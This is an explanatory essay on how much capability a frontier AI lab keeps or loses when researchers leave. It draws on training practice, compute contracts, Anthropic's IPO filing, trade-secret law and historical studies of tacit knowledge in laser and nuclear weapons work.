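# How much of a frontier AI lab's capability leaves when its staff defect

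## What is a frontier AI lab made of, and how can its capability be measured?

A frontier AI lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the best level available at the time. Researchers often leave these labs, sometimes alone to join a rival and sometimes as a group to start a company. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft together. How much capability a lab would lose affects who holds power inside it, because a board can ignore a threat to leave only if what remains is worth running. If little of use would remain, the staff can overrule the people who formally control the company.

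### From raw data to a working model

The model behind a product such as ChatGPT consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text and other data. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then makes the base model useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which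 rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Post-training needs less computing power than pre-training but far more labour, although artificial training data is reducing that need. Since early 2025, a growing share of the improvement in models has come from post-training.

People make decisions all along this path. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains openly available models, described its decisions in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long account of how it built a small model called SmolLM3. Before training starts, a team has to decide why it wants the model, how large to make it, which design to start from and what mixture of data to train it on. Reasoning alone does not settle these choices; scientific papers look like ideal training material, yet they can make small models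 worse. So the team runs ablations, which are small trial runs that change one thing at a time, and adopts only the changes that pass. There are always more possible trials than computing power to run them, so somebody has to judge which ones are worth running.

Developers still have decisions to make after the big run starts. Hugging Face planned to train SmolLM3 on 11 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and started again after the first trillion. Larger runs have the same trouble. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source language models, documents "loss spikes", sudden jumps in a model's error, throughout the training of its largest model. In the first phase of that run, 69% of the spike episodes occurred in stretches of training that the developers later discarded by going back to a saved copy and resuming from there. The usual warning sign was informative only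 in the last ten steps before a spike. Someone has to decide whether to carry on or go back, either at the time or by writing a rule beforehand, and a wrong decision wastes expensive machine time.

### The parts of a lab

The weights take up little storage compared with everything that produced them. A lab also keeps its carefully cleaned and sorted training data, the code that runs the training, and records of past experiments, including failures. The records of failures are important because, as Hugging Face points out, published papers mostly show what worked. Some of the files contain algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished training methods that can be written down and that give the lab an advantage.

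A lab also needs computing power, or compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2025. The plausible range is 1.25 to 2.2 million. Its median estimate for Anthropic was 1.2 million. Both companies rent most of this hardware from cloud providers, so what they hold is a set of contracts. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its compute to serve customers and the other half as research compute, meaning experiments and training.

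A lab also has money, customers and a brand. Anthropic held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, according to Fried's *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026). More than 1,900 customers had each brought it at least $1 million over the preceding year, according to Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026). But 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based sales, and many customers had signed no long commitment. The customer base is less secure than the cash, because customers who pay by use can leave once a rival's model is clearly better.

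The last part is the staff. Franzen puts Anthropic's personnel costs for the same half-year at $3.15 billion, out of operating expenses of about $17 billion, compared with $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure. These costs are a poor guide to what the staff contribute, because a rival with the same budget could rent the same chips and still not know what to run on them. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* lists what the most sought-after researchers bring beyond papers and code: judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience with enormous experiments, and the ability to recruit others like themselves. Part of this is tacit knowledge, skill that people use without having written it down.

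### Serving, building and choosing

A walkout affects three of a lab's capabilities to different degrees: serving today's model, building the next one, and choosing what to build.

Serving a model requires its weights, chips to run them on and engineers who keep the service up, but not the people who trained it. Companies around the world run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and most of these companies played no part in the training. A lab does need some staff to watch for faults and to fine-tune the model further, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a way to keep it current without repeating pre-training. Still, a lab that lost most of its researchers could in principle keep selling the same product if enough of its operations engineers stayed.

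Building the next model takes research compute, data, working code and a team that can run them together. Hugging Face estimates in a guide that two or three people with enough compute could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, and that a team needs a few more people for each further speciality. This is better evidence about repeating a known result than about getting a new one, because it concerns a level the frontier has long since passed, with methods that are now public, and comes from a team whose own model was small. If the estimate did hold at the frontier, even a badly depleted lab could recover quickly. Hugging Face also argues in the guide that teams learn by doing, so a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year. If so, a practised team is more capable than the same number of equally clever people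 who have not worked together.

Setting a research direction means deciding which ideas to test and which large training runs to pay for. Labs spend a good deal of their money working this out. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at about $5 billion, and found that only about 10% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The share for final training runs was also low at two much smaller Chinese companies, at about 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax.

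These estimates measure spending rather than calculations, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. They also don't measure judgement directly, since a lab with poor judgement would also spend heavily on experiments and learn less from them. But they do show that a lab could keep the compute for a final run and still lack most of what it needs to decide what that run should be.

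### Time to match and time to catch up

Outsiders cannot observe research judgement, but they can test the models it helps produce. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best available models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. A model's score can also be converted into a lag, the number of months since the leading models reached the same score.

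A team that leaves a lab faces two such delays. Time to match is how many months the team needs to reach the level its old lab had on the day it left. Time to catch up is how many months it needs to reach the frontier as it stands at that later date. The two differ because other labs keep improving while the team works.

Take an invented case. A team leaves a lab whose best model scores 150, the highest score anywhere. It spends a year raising money, renting chips, rewriting code and training, and at the end of that year it has a model that scores 150. Its time to match is 12 months. The frontier has moved on to 164 in the meantime. What happens next depends on how fast the team improves from there:

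| Months after the exit | Frontier | Team gaining 28 points a year | Team gaining 21 points a year | Team gaining 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | no model | no model | no model |
| 12 | 164 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 24 | 178 | 178 | 171 | 164 |
| 36 | 192 | at the frontier | 192 | 178 |

If all three teams take the same time to match the frontier's starting level, the fastest catches up with the frontier after 24 months and the middle one after 36. The slowest stays a year behind because it improves only as fast as the frontier does. A team that matches the starting level after M months, and then gains r points a year while the frontier gains g, catches up after M × r ÷ (r − g) months from the start. If r is no larger than g, it never catches up.

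The company that the team left still holds the weights, so it doesn't have to rebuild the model. But if its research stalls for six months while its competitors continue at their usual pace, it will end up 7 points behind them and will have to improve faster than they do to catch up.

Another reason matching should be the easier of the two is that a follower can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the failed experiments. It can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly push the frontier forward, because it needs a stronger model to copy. Denain and Wu looked for the follower's advantage in their spending figures. If it exists, followers should put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai did not, and with only three companies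 to compare, the question remains open.

Chinese labs show that a capable group can repeatedly reach the leaders' earlier levels within months and still remain behind. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, and every model at the front of the index has been American. The Chinese labs were not founded by staff who left American ones, so their lag does not predict how far behind a team of defectors would be.

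Months are still a rough unit. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models of 2026 an average of four months behind the best closed ones, a gap of 8 points, but at 14 points a year that gap would be nearly seven months. The frontier moves in jumps as labs release models, so a delay depends on when one measures it. It also depends on the subject, and in hacking and related skills the October 2026 figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* was six to seven months. Public scores cover models that outsiders can test, and labs have better ones in house. This bias matters particularly for departures, because a team that leaves knows how good its old lab's unreleased model was. The index does not include that model, so a time to match that starts from public scores will usually be too short.

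### Four ways to leave

How long a departed team needs also depends on how it leaves. A founding group can leave together to start a new lab. According to Contrary Research, an investor-run research site, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Dario Amodei, its vice-president of safety and policy, Daniela Amodei, and several colleagues left to start Anthropic in 2021. Such a group keeps its leaders and working habits, but it has no weights or customers, and no compute until it can pay for some.

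An individual who moves to a rival is in the opposite situation. In 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind most current models, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. Both were joining labs that already had everything else, and most of their old colleagues stayed. But one prominent departure may set off others, as Axios observed, and so do more damage to the old lab. This happens to spinouts too. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year, and stresses how much research programmes depend on trust and long-lasting teams.

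If most of a lab's staff left for the same employer, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do, the team would stay largely together and have wealthy backing from the start. This is the worst case for the old lab, because few people would remain who know how its systems work together. Whether the team could resume work immediately would depend on what the new employer already had and what it was allowed to use.

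In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company hires a startup's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. The staff can then legally keep using what they built, and the startup gets money. Google made such a deal with the chatbot company Character.ai in 2024, paying more than $2 billion to hire its co-founder Shazeer and part of his team. The deal did not bind Shazeer to Google permanently, and he was free to take the job at OpenAI two years later.

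## Which assets stay with the company?

Staff who leave a lab have no right to take its property with them, except under a licence-and-hire deal. The company still owns its weights, code and records. It also keeps its contracts for computing power, and must keep paying for them even if no one is left to use the chips. Its customers may stay too, but they are free to leave.

The best figures for the size of these holdings come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company files an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its S-1 in October 2026 and amended it in November, shortly before it listed on the Nasdaq.

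### Weights, code and records

Employment contracts normally give the employer whatever staff make at work, and US copyright law treats code written on the job as the employer's. Whether copyright covers model weights is unsettled, because they are set by a training program rather than a person. Labs therefore protect weights mainly by keeping them secret and restricting access to the files. A defecting team that took a copy would have nothing to rebuild, but it would give the old lab an easy lawsuit, and any cloud provider or large customer would have good reason to avoid the team.

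A lab owns its model weights but has less physical control over them, because they usually sit on another company's machines. Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private research firm Sacra. A licence can weaken that control further, because a company that already has the right to use a lab's technology, as Microsoft has with OpenAI's, could hire the lab's departing staff and let them keep working with it.

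The company also keeps its code, but the people who understand it may leave. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research. Anthropic also warned that it could lose sight of its own operations as it relies more on Claude for engineering. After a walkout, the remaining engineers might face a large body of code that no person ever knew well, or they might get the model to explain and repair it.

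Training data is harder to keep exclusive. Much of it comes from the public web, where anyone with enough time and money can collect it again. The lab's advantage is in its cleaning and filtering, the ratings it has paid people to produce, and the examples it has generated with its own models. Data licensed from publishers comes with terms and an end date, and the lab has to keep paying for it.

Experiment logs probably lose more value than any other records when staff leave. A log usually records a trial's settings and result, but often omits why somebody thought the trial was worth running or why the team distrusted a good result. A new researcher could read every entry and still have to repeat some of the experiments to understand the results.

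### What the law lets a leaver use

A company can also try to stop former employees from using what they remember. In the United States it would rely on trade secret law, meaning the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and state laws that mostly follow one model statute. These laws protect information that has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it out, as long as its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. They prohibit acquiring a secret by improper means, and using or disclosing it in breach of a duty of secrecy, but they allow anyone to work out the same thing independently.

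Courts do not let an employer claim a worker's general skill, knowledge and experience, even if the worker gained all of it on the employer's time. Applied to an AI researcher, the distinction looks roughly like this:

| What the leaver has | Usual legal position |
|---|---|
| Skill at diagnosing a failing training run | Free to use |
| A method that the lab has published | Free to use, because it is no longer secret |
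| A copy of the lab's private training code | Protected, and making the copy may itself be unlawful |
| The exact data mixture of an unreleased model, from memory | Can be protected, because memorising a secret does not make it the leaver's own |
| Knowledge that a promising method failed at large scale | Can be protected, but misuse is very hard to prove |

The last row matters a great deal in AI research because labs spend much of their research compute on experiments, and a new lab could save a good part of that cost by knowing which ones had failed. The former employer of the new lab's staff would have to prove that someone had skipped an experiment because of secret knowledge, and the only evidence would be that the new lab never ran it.

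Judges also differ on whether they can bar someone from a job. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a manager from starting work at a rival for several months, on the theory that he would inevitably use PepsiCo's secrets there. A California appeals court rejected that theory in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). The federal act takes a middle position. It lets a judge restrict someone's new job only on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows. California, where most leading American labs are based, also refuses to enforce noncompete clauses, which makes it easier for staff to leave for a competitor.

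xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tested these rules twice. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model before accepting a job at OpenAI. The next month a federal judge issued a temporary order that kept him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. So even in California a court can hold up a move if the old employer has evidence about particular files.

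xAI's suit against OpenAI itself, filed in September 2025, went worse. xAI claimed that OpenAI had hired away its staff in order to get its secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026, though she allowed xAI to file a new version. She found that xAI had described misconduct by people who left, without adequately tying OpenAI to it. Hiring a rival's employees, even several who are accused of taking files, was not enough.

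Apple's suit against OpenAI alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of people it was considering hiring, Axios reports. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. If Apple can prove the allegation, it will have linked the misconduct to the new employer itself, which Judge Lin found xAI's complaint had failed to do.

These rules offer limited help to a lab that loses most of its staff at once. The departure itself would be lawful, so the lab would need evidence that staff copied files or that a new employer asked for secrets. Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI research. xAI waited five months just for a ruling on whether its complaint against OpenAI was adequate, and the best models typically gain about six points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time.

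### Compute contracts

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy or lease computing capacity in Anthropic's original filing (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). These commitments had grown by the amendment of 10 November, which put all purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

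Long-term compute contracts are valuable while chips are scarce. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic needed more capacity than it had arranged and bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. Sacra reports that this was the main reason Anthropic's margins fell that quarter, when it had an operating loss of $567 million. A team that left would have to buy compute in the same market without its old employer's long-term contracts.

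After a walkout, the same cloud contracts could become the company's largest problem. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was just under $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year, which is slightly less than the $70.7 billion due over the following 12 months. If the departures stopped revenue from growing, even without driving any customers away, revenue would not cover the compute bills, let alone salaries.

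Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weak. But a lab that lost its researchers could see its revenue stall even in a booming market, and its rivals would then be well placed to take its customers.

Some contract terms reduce this burden. Anthropic pays the three cloud companies only as they deliver the capacity, so if a data centre opens late, the payments for it also start later. Its contracts with SpaceX, whose AI arm competes with it, have a 90-day notice period, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A short notice period would let a shrinking lab drop capacity quickly, but a supplier with the same right could withdraw the chips just as quickly. A lab might also resell unused capacity, if its contracts allow it and chips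 are still scarce.

Change-of-control clauses let one side end or renegotiate a contract when the other side gets a new owner. A walkout would not normally trigger such a clause, because it doesn't change who owns the company. A rescue takeover afterwards might, and the company would then have to bargain with its suppliers while weakened by the departures.

### Cash and the backers' money

Cash depends less on a lab's staff than any other asset the lab keeps. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and equivalents and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and it could borrow another $14.8 billion. Its stock market listing has since raised tens of billions more. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) points out that the company's interest income in the first half of the year, $1.1 billion, exceeded its operating loss.

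How long Anthropic's cash would last depends almost entirely on its compute contracts. Its September holdings equal about 20 years of personnel costs at the rate of early 2026, so if it lost much of its staff, it could afford to offer replacements very high salaries. But after the first $70.7 billion, its compute commitments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. With no revenue, its cash and investments would cover roughly a year and a half of those commitments. This is an extreme case, since a lab that still had a working model would keep selling it. The time needed to find replacements and get them working together would probably be a much bigger constraint than money.

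Funding that backers have promised is less dependable than cash the company already holds. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and Amazon's money depends on milestones for computing capacity, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If revenue fell after a walkout, Anthropic could lose some of this funding when it most needed it. Anthropic has redacted the targets, so outsiders can't tell how far revenue could fall before the company lost funding.

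The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of the rent that Anthropic owes on leased chips. Anthropic cannot draw the money as cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. A billion dollars of notes would grow to about $1.31 billion in three years at the lower rate and $1.47 billion at the higher one. The arrangement lets Anthropic keep using the chips through a difficult period but leaves it with a larger debt afterwards.

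### What Anthropic tells investors about its people

Nolan lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the five risks that stood out to her in the filing. Warnings about key people are standard in such documents, partly because they protect a company from lawsuits, so they are little evidence of how badly a departure would hurt the company. The voting arrangements are more informative because Anthropic had to decide what should happen when particular people leave.

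Anthropic's seven co-founders together control a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the board. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, but the trust would run Anthropic once enough founders had left. A walkout led by the founders would therefore leave Anthropic with the same weights, contracts and cash, but under different control.

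Ordinary employees at Anthropic get a special class of stock that gives them votes on a few matters but no money. According to Rijo, they lose it if they go to work for a rival. Losing those votes is a weak reason to stay for someone who no longer wants to work there.

### Customers and brand

Customers are the easiest asset to lose. Many of Anthropic's contracts let them cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of September, customers had signed up for $13.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, equal to about 75 days of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue over the first nine months of 2026, so a few of them leaving or cutting back could noticeably reduce it. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to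 companies that accept multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would give it more time to respond to a shock.

Few customers would probably follow the researchers directly, because businesses buy a model's output and a team that has just left has no model to sell. Until the team matches its old lab, dissatisfied customers are more likely to go to an established competitor. Moving is easy for them. Sacra notes that companies often use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and shift work between the two as new releases change which is better at a task. Spellbook, which sells contract review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released its own legal product.

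Mowshowitz reports that in the summer of 2026, users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, though seasonal habits may explain part of the slowdown. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion in three months, which suggests that customers don't rush to leave as soon as a rival pulls ahead. But these customers could expect Anthropic to release something better soon, and after a mass departure of staff they might not.

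The brand stays because the company owns the trademarks, but how much value it keeps probably depends on who the customers are and why the staff left. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and presumably few of them knew who trained the model. Anthropic earns only about a fifth of its revenue from subscriptions, and it has marketed itself partly on trust. Resignations over safety would damage that reputation in a way that departures for higher pay would not.

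### How fast a retained model loses value

A model's weights work as well in their second year as in their first, but they lose value as better and cheaper models appear. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro led ARC-AGI-2, a test made of abstract visual puzzles, with a score of 54% when it came out in December 2025. By mid-February 2026, an updated version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 85%.

Single tests can jump like this, so a broad index gives a steadier picture. If the frontier keeps gaining 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and open-weight models stay 8 points behind it, a model that led in December 2025 and received no improvements would fare as follows:

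| Date | Best closed models | Best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Level with it | 8 points below it |
| June 2026 | 7 points above it | 1 point below it |
| December 2026 | 14 points above it | 6 points above it |

The open-weight column matters more for the company's income because, soon after six months, customers could get an equally good model from any firm that hosts open-weight models. Competition would then push the price down towards the cost of the hardware. For example, the American company Fireworks hosts Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026.

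Anthropic's own prices have fallen too. In November 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A year later it was selling a successor, Opus 5.5, for $4 and $20. If Anthropic had stopped at Opus 4.5 while a competitor built the equivalent of Opus 5.5, it would have had to charge less than $4 per million input tokens for the older model to attract customers.

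A company with few researchers left could still slow the decline by training the old model further. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 on the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a firm can get a useful new product out of a base model that others trained. But Composer specializes in coding, and keeping a general model competitive across many subjects would take a larger team.

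The company also keeps any models it has trained but not yet released. If one of them were 7 points better than anything on the market, the company could lose six months of research and still release a product as good as its competitors' newest.

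## What do departing researchers take with them?

A researcher who leaves a lab without copying any files still takes knowledge, though the lab keeps some of it too. If the researcher tells a rival about an unpublished training method, both companies can use it. But if everyone who knows how to run a large training job leaves, the lab loses that skill. Departures can therefore both give knowledge to rivals and leave the lab without skills it had, and some precautions against leaks make losing skills more likely.

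### Secrets, skills and judgement

Algorithmic secrets are the easiest to carry. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND report that draws on discussions with 20 experts, found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect, and some of the most important ideas could leak in an overheard phone call.

The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022, is simple enough for a departing researcher to remember. It is a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computing between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. The two should grow in proportion, so a lab with four times the compute should double both. DeepMind tested the rule with a model of 70 billion weights, which beat an older DeepMind model four times its size that had used about as much compute. *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026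 post by Buck and Anders from the AI safety group Redwood Research, says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the rule before DeepMind published it.

Skill in running large training jobs is harder to pass on. Hugging Face, for example, restarted its SmolLM3 run after a trillion tokens even though nothing had crashed. The team noticed that the model was scoring worse than an older, smaller one had at the same stage. They ruled out the parts of the setup they had already tested and found that the training code had given chips working in parallel the same random starting values. A less experienced team might have blamed the data or let the run finish.

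Researchers also remember what failed. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training the reasoning model R1, it described two approaches that hadn't worked for it, one of them a search technique borrowed from game-playing programs. Buck and Anders think OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not by itself bring enormous gains. A researcher who left could have warned a new lab not to expect them.

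Judgement about research direction is most valuable before anyone has a result. By November 2023, OpenAI had begun the work that became o1, its first reasoning model, which it released in September 2024. In between, someone had to decide how much compute to give a method not yet proven in any product. After the release, every competitor knew that the approach worked and could fund it with much less risk. Good judgement is also hard to tell from luck, since even a leading researcher makes only a few decisions of that size.

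Well-known researchers can also bring others with them. Axios reports that one or two key hires can lead to more, and that Nvidia hired the team behind the startup Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, another of the transformer's inventors. A departed team can also recruit to fill gaps in its knowledge. If nobody on the team understands how the old lab filtered its data, they can try to hire the former colleague who does, though the legal limits on using the old lab's secrets still apply.

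### Lasers that nobody could build from a paper

Sociologists of science have long discussed the idea that skill passes mainly between people. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

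Collins visited the laboratories and asked how they had learned to build the laser. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. They learned through visits and phone calls to a laboratory with a working laser, or by exchanging people. Of the 12 transfers of know-how he traced, four involved someone moving for a long period, for example on a fellowship. Every laboratory that taught another had built a working laser itself. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one failed.

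Part of the trouble was secrecy. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little. But even willing teachers did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A team that tried to follow these instructions found the work impossible, while an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes, which worked perfectly well. Collins estimates that the team needlessly lost perhaps six months and £2,000.

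Collins warned that he had picked a case likely to suit his argument. The field was new, so scientists had not absorbed the relevant skills during their training, and a laser is a physical object whose failures are easy to see. His study also shows that people can pass on skill without changing employers. AI labs don't let competitors watch their training runs, so hiring probably matters more for spreading skill between them than it did between the laser builders.

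### Bombs that took years to copy

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would to some extent be "uninvented", and a later generation would have to redo much of the work. The study draws on interviews with American weapons designers and on the history of several countries' programmes. MacKenzie reprinted it in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

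The designers had elaborate computer models but did not fully trust them. One designer counted a prediction as pretty good if the actual explosion came within 25% of it. They used judgement to decide which parts of a model to believe, and younger designers acquired that judgement by working beside older ones. They said a new designer with a background in relevant physics needed five years to become useful. One had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and given up.

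The history gives a rough comparison between programmes that started with documents, with experienced people or with neither:

| Programme | Help from an earlier programme | Time to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 3 years (1942–45) |
| Soviet Union | A spy's diagram and detailed description of the American bomb | 4 years (1945–49) |
| Britain | More than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they helped write from memory | 5 years (1947–52) |
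| France | No known help with the design | 5 years (1955–60) |
| China | Some data that Soviet advisers left behind | About 9 years (1955–64) |

The Soviet case fits the argument well, because the team had a description of a working bomb and still had to repeat the calculations and experiments. The description gave them confidence, which let them pursue fewer approaches at once.

The British case is closer to a staff walkout, and the veterans could not simply start again. They could list the bomb's parts and explain its principle, but Los Alamos had employed about 3,000 technical staff, and the British had not worked on everything. They didn't know, for instance, how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not damage. This suggests that what people leaving an AI lab can rebuild depends on which jobs they did as well as how many of them go. Twenty brilliant researchers from one department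 might have to work out for themselves what the data and hardware teams knew.

None of these times measures know-how alone. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or uranium, and Britain had less money than the United States and struggled to get skilled staff released from other work. Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, is a somewhat better test because it could use existing American material. It opened in September 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents but few experienced designers. Its first two bombs fizzled, and it had no successful test until March 1955. But Livermore had chosen new designs instead of copying old ones, so its failures don't prove that the documents were inadequate.

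Other evidence suggests that written sources can supply much of the knowledge needed for design. Nautilus recounts the Nth Country Experiment, which Livermore ran in the 1960s, in which young physicists with no weapons experience tried to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design, though nobody asked them to build it. MacKenzie also acknowledges that the designers he interviewed had a motive to stress their own judgement, because many opposed a ban on nuclear testing.

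### How far the comparison holds

In frontier training, as in weapons design, full-scale trials are too expensive to run often. Small experiments don't always predict how a very large run will behave, so people who have watched several large runs know things that a newcomer would have to pay to find out. K2-Horizon's developers needed this kind of judgement when their largest model's error kept jumping.

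Training a model is much easier to copy than building a laser or a bomb. Engineers can duplicate a program and its data exactly, whereas two physical devices always differ a little. They can also record almost any number inside a training run, while a nuclear explosion destroys the instruments closest to it. A new team can rent chips and download open-source training code. MacKenzie describes a similar change in weapons work, where later programmes could buy equipment that the early ones had to invent.

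The laser and weapons studies are good evidence that a frontier lab depends on skills nobody has written down, but the timings they report are a poor guide to AI. Tacit knowledge probably matters least for repeating a published result with published code, and most for the first training run at a size nobody on the team has tried. The next section covers studies that measure teams' output after they lose scientists, which are a better test of how much such losses harm a team.

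### How long secrets last

A departing researcher's secrets are worth little if competitors soon learn everything important anyway. The best-known case of a competitor catching up quickly involves OpenAI's o1. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that a model could do much better at mathematics and programming if it learned to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, but it did not publish the training method. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, along with its weights and a description of how it was trained.

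OpenAI had kept the work quiet for at least ten months before that. The secret lasted about 14 months, most of them before customers could use the model. A researcher who left in early 2024 could have given a rival a long head start, but by that December a departing researcher could have added only details. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the useful life of a secret ranges from weeks to years. They give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. A subtle training trick that leaves no trace in a model's answers could stay secret much longer.

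DeepSeek was also already experienced. It reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, the base model for R1, but that figure excluded all the earlier experiments. Analysts have estimated that it spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

Buck and Anders's median guess is that working at a frontier lab is as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future from outside. Lab staff they asked gave similar answers. Buck and Anders hear a lot of industry gossip, and they were judging information useful for making AI safe. A team trying to build a competing model would care more about data recipes and training settings, so inside knowledge could be more useful to it.

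The lag between open-weight and closed models gives an estimate less tied to individual researchers. On a set of tests combined by the research firm SemiAnalysis, open models didn't match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, about 16 months after OpenAI launched it, but they matched GPT-4o in about seven months. Newer estimates come from Epoch AI, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute, whose findings appear in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

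| What the tests cover | Period or date | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, on another index | June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Hacking and related skills | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months | The Decoder |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

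Epoch AI used a lenient standard for its four-month figure, counting an open model as having caught up if its score is statistically hard to distinguish from the older closed model's. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months.

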